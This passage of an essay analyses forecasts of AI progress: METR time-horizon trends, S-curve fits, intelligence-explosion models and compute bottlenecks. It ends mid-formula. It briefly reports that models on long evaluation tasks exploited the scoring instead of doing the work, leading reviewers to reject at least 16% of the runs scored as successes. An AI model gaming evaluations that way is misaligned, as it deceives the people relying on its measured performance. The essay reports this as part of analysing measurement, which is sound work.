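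Some of the apparent steady acceleration in the table comes from changes in method. In January, the new tasks and a change of testing software cut the estimated post-2023 doubling time from 165 to 131 days, even though the models were mostly the same. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

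The starting date matters at least as much. On the new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes (March 2023), GPT-4o 5 minutes (May 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes (November 2025). Horizons rose by about 40% over the first fourteen months, then doubled every 2.6 months, then every 3.7 months. The early estimates are noisy, but a forecaster with only the first two in mid-2024 could easily have declared a plateau just before the fastest growth in the series.

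Part of that burst may come from the scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty changes with human time, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

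Horizons seemed to grow fastest between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the leading models crossed that easy stretch. After it, horizons doubled every 3.7 months, close to the latest figure of 3.6. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result suggests that the 89-day estimate is too fast and that horizons have doubled roughly every four months since early 2025. The November figure of about 110 days is also within Metavert's interval of 104 to 158 days for October's estimate, so it is weak evidence of a second acceleration.

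METR's study of Anthropic's models, covered in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), is one other hint of a second acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The result also depends on which curve is fitted to the data. dprkay found that if the line can also jump when the Mythos models arrive, the new slope is only 1.63 times the old one.

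Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI that works like Celsius does for temperature, where one more unit always means the same increase. Whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" therefore depends partly on the choice of vertical axis. Lewis is right that no chart can settle how much better a model is in absolute terms. Forecasters can avoid some of this problem by asking when AI will be able to do a particular piece of work, because the date doesn't depend on the scale.

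### The argument for an S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the 50% horizon h of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025):

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

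Here d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets how fast the curve rises and δ₂ moves it earlier or later. Growth is almost exponential at first. The inflection point comes at half the ceiling, and after it each month adds less than the one before. METR's original paper placed this point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

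That date implies a low ceiling. On the older task set, the best models had horizons of 94 minutes in April 2025 and 138 minutes in August. If about half the ceiling lay between those values, the ceiling was between 3 and 4.5 hours.

The S-curve fitted the 15 models much more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison was biased towards the S-curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a 10% error counts for much more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (17 minutes) than with GPT-4 (less than a minute). They then compared both curves on the scale they had used for the S-curve. They acknowledge that this is unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

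Models soon passed the ceiling, and one had arguably done so before the paper came out. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, at 289 minutes, although with the very wide interval mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the ceiling.

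### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which has a better rationale. They split a model's horizon into the ability of the underlying language model and the contribution of reasoning:

h = γ₁ · h_base · (1 + γ₂ · h_reasoning)

In the main version, h_base and h_reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time, and h_reasoning is zero for models without reasoning training. The two are multiplied because reasoning helps little without a strong base model. On this account, base ability was already flattening when reasoning arrived and became the main source of growth. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

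They also prove, more generally, that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly exponentially until the last component bends, then levels off. A long exponential record is therefore compatible with a plateau just ahead. But the growth rate of such a product falls a little each time a component flattens, so on a logarithmic scale it can only bend downwards, whereas METR's trend became steeper around 2024. The fitted model can bend upwards because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning start from nothing and then add to the growth rate.

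The two-part model had an error of 204 when both parts were S-curves and 2,875 when they were exponentials. Both versions fitted worse than the single S-curve, but Ge and colleagues estimated them differently, so their errors are not strictly comparable with the single curve's.

The two-part projection stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. By that date the reasoning part has only just passed half its ceiling, so it could add at most one more doubling. Actual horizons grew faster than both curves predicted. At METR's original seven-month rate, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025 would have grown to about six hours by early July, but Opus 4.6 had already reached roughly twice that in February. By November, Faisal reports, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or forty hours. METR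 had changed its tasks again by then, which makes the last comparison rougher, but the gap between six hours and forty is large.

So the curves were wrong, in the opposite direction from the one Ge and colleagues warned about. Their broader argument holds up better. They presented the curves as a plausible alternative, accepted that exponential growth might continue, and said the outcome depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. No curve fitted to past horizons can show whether one will.

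### Why the ceiling stays hidden

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't fit S-curves because the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different predicted ceilings.

A little algebra shows how bad the problem is. Let E be the horizon on a pure exponential. An S-curve with the same early growth and a ceiling γ then has the value

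h = E / (1 + E/γ)

While E is small compared with γ, the denominator is close to 1 and the ceiling has almost no effect. In this invented example, two S-curves share the same early growth but have ceilings that differ by a factor of ten:

| Pure exponential | S-curve with a 100-hour ceiling | S-curve with a 1,000-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 12 hours | 10.7 hours | 11.9 hours |
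| 100 hours | 50 hours | 91 hours |

At the level of Opus 4.6, the two S-curves differ by about 10%. METR's interval for that model's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to show which curve the model was on. The difference becomes obvious only at horizons near 100 hours, which models would reach about a year later if horizons double every four months.

A limit at 100 hours would hardly show in the data up to early 2026, so the straight line so far doesn't prove that no ceiling is near. For the same reason, there is reason to distrust any inflection point fitted to that data.

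### A year from May 2026

How much the choice of curve matters is easiest to see with the 80% horizon, which is closer to what an employer would need. Suppose that it stood at 3.1 hours in May 2026, within the range of 3 to 4 hours that Metavert gives for the top models. The flattening curve below is an S-curve with a ceiling of 4 hours, whose early growth had a four-month doubling time:

| Date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Flattening curve |
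|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| August 2026 | 5.2 hours | 4.2 hours | 3.4 hours |
| November 2026 | 8.8 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| May 2027 | 24.8 hours | 10.2 hours | 3.9 hours |

A single new measurement in August could hardly distinguish these paths. Even for Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was well within METR's measurement range, the upper end of the interval was 2.3 times the estimate. By May 2027, it would be easy to tell whether progress had followed the flattening curve. Distinguishing a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one would still require measurements of several models, because those forecasts differ by a factor of only 2.4.

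Recent growth supports the four-month column. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes in August 2025. The horizon reached 3.1 hours nine months later, a doubling about every three months, but METR changed its tasks and software in between. If that change raised GPT-5's 80% horizon by 55%, as it did its 50% horizon, the doubling time would be almost exactly four months.

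Naam cites an extrapolation, reconstructed from ECI scores, that is already past the end of the table. It puts the best horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam also cites OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), whose central estimate for work inside the company is about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter.

### Few models and fewer long tasks

All of these curves are based on very little data. Ge and colleagues had 15 models, and METR's January estimates covered 14, of which 11 had set records. METR's researchers need at least one to two weeks per model because they run it six times on every task, check the runs for cheating and often have to repair the tasks. They skip some important releases. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon. When a year has only a handful of points, one missing or unusual model can change the slope.

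Long tasks are even scarcer. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those and estimated the rest. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate. METR typically gets about four human attempts at each task, so a single data point for a 40-hour task would take around 160 hours of skilled work.

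The best models now succeed at nearly all of METR's tasks, so their 50% horizons are longer than most of the tasks, and the estimates depend heavily on the statistical method. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in how it constrained the fitted curve and lowered the estimate to 12. Since 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks.

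Cheating also distorts results on long tasks. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes, because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. If reviewers miss such runs more often with newer models, the measured trend will be too steep.

Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time.

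The reanalysis could not test for an error that grows with task length. For example, METR's stronger programmers may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, so METR would have underestimated the rate of growth.

### Work that a computer cannot score

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers in METR's November update. The update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

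Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on tasks its own staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

These results show that ability is lower on such work, but a single round of tests cannot show how fast it is rising. A model could be far behind on judgement and still be improving at it as fast as at programming. There is little evidence on the rate of improvement. The widening gap that Naam reports is the most direct sign so far that practical ability is rising more slowly, but the OpenAI figures behind it cover one company from June to October 2026.

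### Progress that comes from spending more

Part of the measured progress comes from giving models more computation for each task, which can raise the score of an unchanged model, as with o1. Epoch AI notes that companies expanded this computation at about the same time as they increased reinforcement learning. The steeper line for reasoning models reflects both changes, and the analysis cannot separate their effects.

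The trend can be sustainable even if spending rises, because longer tasks are also worth more. If horizons double every four months, they grow 512-fold in three years, and so does the human labour that each task replaces. Spending per task could then also grow 512-fold without making AI more expensive relative to a person. The trend would be harder to sustain if spending had to grow faster than the horizon, because each doubling would make AI more expensive relative to the labour it replaces.

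Researchers would need a long series of tests with a fixed budget per task to find out which is happening. METR instead checks that each model had a large enough budget, so that its time horizons reflect what the model can do when the budget doesn't limit it. WeirdML, which gives models five attempts and no tools, is the closest of Epoch AI's four measures to a fixed-budget test, and it is the only one on which progress did not speed up.

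## Could AI that does AI research cause a sudden jump?

Trend lines mostly describe progress that people made. AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones, which could change the pace in a way that earlier data would not reveal. If better models speed up research, each improvement could help produce the next one sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

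### The feedback loop

Even if an AI company's chips and staff stay the same, better software lets those chips do more AI research, and that research produces still better software. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that a company can make only once: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on.

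Whether progress speeds up depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles with each doubling of the total research done so far. Software quality here means the amount of research AI can do per chip.

Each doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the one before. With a return of exactly one, the AI workforce has doubled too, so the next doubling takes just as long. With a return above one, the workforce grows faster than the work, and progress accelerates without more chips or people. That is a software intelligence explosion. With a return below one, progress slows down. If AI does all the research,

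time for the next doubling = 2^(1 − r) × time for the last one

In this invented example, the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Doubling of total research | Return of 0.5 | Return of 1 | Return of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
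| AI workforce after four doublings | 4 times larger | 16 times larger | 64 times larger |

With a return of 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Some physical limit would stop the process first, but the gains before then could be enormous.

A return only slightly above one gives a much slower explosion. At 1.07, the first four doublings take 12, 11.4, 10.9 and 10.4 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes 21 years. A sudden jump therefore requires a return well above one or a short first doubling. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, the whole series would happen twelve times faster.

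### Experiments need chips too

The main objection to this model is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If the AI workforce grows tenfold while the number of chips stays the same, many of the new ideas will have to wait to be tested. The AI researchers also run on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

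software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for research)^0.45

With computation held constant, ten times as much labour gives 3.5 times as much progress, and a hundred times as much gives about 13 times. Doubling the AI workforce raises research output by 46%. An explosion would then require the return to that output to exceed 1.8 instead of one.

The bottleneck could be tighter than this formula implies. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computation, extra labour would add nothing once all the chips were in use. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI developers to estimate how far labour can replace computation. Labour could do so quite easily in one version of the analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of leading models.

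One reply to the objection is that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a company can train an equally good test model with half the computation, it can run twice as many tests on the same chips. AI systems doing the research could also choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. The reply is weaker for methods that have to be tested at full size, since small experiments may provide little evidence about them.

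Another reply is that companies keep buying chips. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. More chips would relieve the bottleneck, but the acceleration would then depend on how fast suppliers can deliver them. That makes a sudden jump less likely than if software improvements alone were enough.

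### Tadepalli's two conditions

Another problem with the simple feedback loop is that it treats enough copies of a weak AI as equal to one strong AI. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of computation. An explosion requires a return above one on both.

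If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can't go faster than

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. At σ = 0, extra work doesn't help. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61.

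| Tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

The limit rises very steeply as AI takes over the last human tasks. But if only capability improves, the company has no extra AI labour to help it approach that limit, and spreads the same chips over more tasks.

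Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by comparing two growth rates. AI's efficiency at a fixed task has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. To estimate how much research AI takes over with each doubling, Tadepalli looks at how human working time is spread over short and long tasks, using 96 tasks that METR timed people on. On this estimate, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research that still needs people. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

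The 60% figure depends on METR's tasks resembling AI research. They are mostly programming tasks with checkable answers, whereas research also involves deciding what to study and how to interpret ambiguous results. If AI systems reach longer time horizons but still can't do some of that work, the figure is too high, and people could remain the bottleneck for much longer.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. The capability return and the efficiency return both exceeded one in 49% of the draws. Only the capability return exceeded one in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

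### The rate that matters most

The most important unknown is how fast efficiency is improving. In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency improvement led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

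Tadepalli combines four published estimates of the rate. Dividing each by the growth in research staff gives very different returns:

| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computation to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computation to train an image-recognition model to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
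| Gains in language models that do not depend on their size | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The last estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but found that a factor of 2,700 came from changes that helped because models were also getting bigger. The other changes produced only a 2.6-fold gain over those eleven years. If they are right, much of the past improvement would not continue at a company that could not add chips.

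Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change estimates of that progress by nearly a factor of ten.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computation for experiments, which the paper names as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. For a rough estimate of its effect, suppose that research computation grew fourfold a year, like Anthropic's total spending, and that Greenblatt's formula holds. Some of the past efficiency gains would then have come from extra computation rather than extra staff. With chips fixed, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.5, or to about 0.6 if each efficiency gain also reduces the computation that experiments need. Anthropic's total spending is a poor proxy for spending on experiments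 because it includes the cost of serving customers. Still, Tadepalli's return is so close to one that accounting for experiments could easily push it below one.

The paper also has an important omission that could make a sudden jump look less likely than it is. Its model would count an AI that was better than any person at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency, so Tadepalli says it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. The model also never reaches full automation, because some tasks always remain for people.

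### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Tadepalli mostly uses data from before AI did much AI research. METR instead looked for signs that the loop had already started at Anthropic, and published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although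 AI companies give it free use of their models.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

Including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos, with no change in the rate afterwards. The newer internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

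The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult the tasks are assumed to be, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration would come from an error in the starting point.

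METR acknowledges that the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so for most of the first year METR was measuring progress under the older training method. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve faster, so some of the rise after October 2025 could come from the switch to reasoning models, which had only partly affected the earlier average.

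Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Given the range of results, the public evidence supports little more than the claim that progress is somewhat faster, and quite possibly twice as fast.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

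METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and Brinsa reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

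METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But companies also need computation to test ideas, not just to train models. Tadepalli argues in his November post that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computation for experiments.

If labour and computation rise by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula gives labour 55% of the credit and computation 45%. Of METR's 80%, AI labour would get 44 percentage points and the additional computation 36. If the question is how much slower Anthropic would be without AI, it is reasonable to credit AI with both, since Anthropic arguably would not have added that computation without AI researchers to use it. For a software intelligence explosion, only the 44 points from AI labour count, because chips are fixed by definition.

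Outsiders can't do much to settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The redacted material includes details of possible bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, which is close to the rate that Tadepalli's result depends on most. Anthropic said publishing this material could help other developers speed up. METR had sole control over its conclusions and could say where it relied on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

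Anthropic's own statements point to a similar pace. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These sources draw on much of the same internal data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

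### From twice the pace to ten times the speed

A doubling in the pace of progress may require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that Anthropic's researchers would have to work roughly ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The calculation has three steps:

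1. AI capabilities depend on training computation as well as software. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up of labour has to be the square of the speed-up of software, which gives 4 to 9 times.
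3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need a larger speed-up to maintain it, perhaps 10 times.

The first step is simple arithmetic. If software used to provide half of all progress and computation the other half, software's contribution has to triple for total progress to double. If software provided two thirds, its contribution only has to grow by a factor of 2.5.

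METR's other figures lead to quite different results. The table below uses Cotra's assumptions that labour and experiments matter equally and that software previously provided half of all progress. It leaves out the third step, which would raise every figure by an uncertain amount.

| Change in the overall pace | Due to AI | Speed-up of researchers, experiments on old trend | Speed-up if experiments grow equally |
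|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100% | 9 times | 3 times |
| 2.8 times (top of METR's interval) | 80% | 15 times | 3.9 times |
| 1.9 times (METR's main estimate) | 80% | 6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 80% | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |

The largest differences come from the assumption about experiments. If Anthropic expanded computation for research in step with its researchers' speed, as Tadepalli thinks it had reason to do, no squaring is needed, and METR's main estimate requires researchers to be only 2.4 times as fast. Cotra's tenfold figure is possible, but it requires a large acceleration, mostly due to AI, with little extra computation for experiments.

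Cotra notes that the result is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji reactions. Staff may also have been thinking of tasks they would not have done without AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. AI makes those experiments much faster, but they were presumably less promising than the ones people ran, so they are worth less.

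Greenblatt uses a stricter definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain could mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical employees got four hours of work done in every hour. In April 2026, Greenblatt doubted that the company had reached even that. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so METR's result surprised someone who had studied the question closely.

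In Tadepalli's October model, with σ at 0.61, a tenfold speed-up is impossible unless AI can do at least 59% of research tasks. If AI could do only the 26% that Claude led in August, and people did everything else without help, the maximum speed-up would be 2.2 times. Anthropic's staff also use AI for work that they lead themselves, so the 26% understates AI's contribution. But a tenfold speed-up would require AI to have removed most of the delays in that work too.

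### Why an acceleration may not become a jump

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's published estimate doesn't show whether the acceleration is compounding, because it only compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards. Compounding would mean that the rate also kept rising during the second period, and a single year of scores, with an uncertain slope, is too little data to tell whether it did.

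The third step of Cotra's calculation shows that even the doubled pace may not last. If AI stopped getting better at research, its users would keep their present speed-up, but ideas would keep getting harder to find. Progress would gradually slow towards its old rate, though AI would be more capable than it would otherwise have been. Years later, this might look more like a jump of about a year's progress than a lasting acceleration.

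The clearest jump at Anthropic so far does not seem to have come from AI doing AI research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of the company's previous trend. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the main advances and reported that they had made these advances "without significant aid" from the AI models of the time. It said it could not publish the supporting details. Greenblatt suspected that a larger or better first stage of training was a substantial cause of the jump.

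Human researchers can therefore still produce a jump without a feedback loop, and AI could make such jumps more frequent even if the return is not above one. If discoveries as large as the one behind Mythos depend on how much research a company does, doubling its research output should roughly double how often they occur, at least until ideas become harder to find.

For the feedback loop itself to cause a jump, AI research would need to be much more automated than METR found. METR reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind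 that conclusion too.

Research could speed up abruptly if AI took over the last human tasks within a short time, because the maximum speed of research rises steeply near full automation. Even then, a company would have to train each new model before that model could do any research. As long as training takes weeks or months, it limits how quickly each model can help produce a better one, unless AI finds improvements that work on models already trained.

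## What could make AI progress stall?

Even if AI speeds up research, progress could slow because companies run short of other inputs, such as chips, money or training data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists seven possible bottlenecks. Each has possible remedies, so the report leaves open which would cause a plateau of several years and which would only slow progress.

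### Chips, power and money

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the world total because it started with a small share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power.

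The leading companies can't keep increasing their computation faster than the world's supply grows once they use most of it. In Epoch AI's example, two companies start with a combined 20% share and quadruple their computation every year while the world's triples. They reach about 80% around the end of 2030. The limit could come sooner, because Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, the two companies would reach 80% near the end of 2028. After that, their computation could grow little faster than chip production. Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth in chip sales is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

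Higher spending could raise chip production, but investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that, once the leading companies are using all the available chips, fourfold annual growth in computing power would require this spending to more than double every year, even as chips improve. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

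Construction also takes longer at larger scales. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Investors want to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for a much larger one, so slow construction also delays the next investment decision. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

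So far, spending has grown faster than that 2025 analysis assumed. It assumed 2.2-fold growth a year for OpenAI, but the company's president has since testified that it would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Limits on power have not stopped the expansion either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computation, energy, data and investment can all keep growing at their present rates until 2030.

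A smaller limit, on how long it is worth training a model, may arrive first. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in computation per model since 2018 to longer training runs. It estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that leading models' runs will reach that length around 2027. Companies would then need to add chips faster to keep computation growing at the same rate.

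Chips are already scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year, and demand perhaps tenfold. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that customers still wanted more. Because companies need the same chips to serve customers and to do research, a shortage could slow development well before 2030. But a shortage also raises the prices AI companies can charge, and the extra revenue helps them pay for more chips.

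### Time horizons with less computation

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would matter. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computation. A company whose computation grows more slowly would therefore lose progress in two ways. Because computation and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

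future horizon growth = future computation growth × (past horizon growth / past computation growth)

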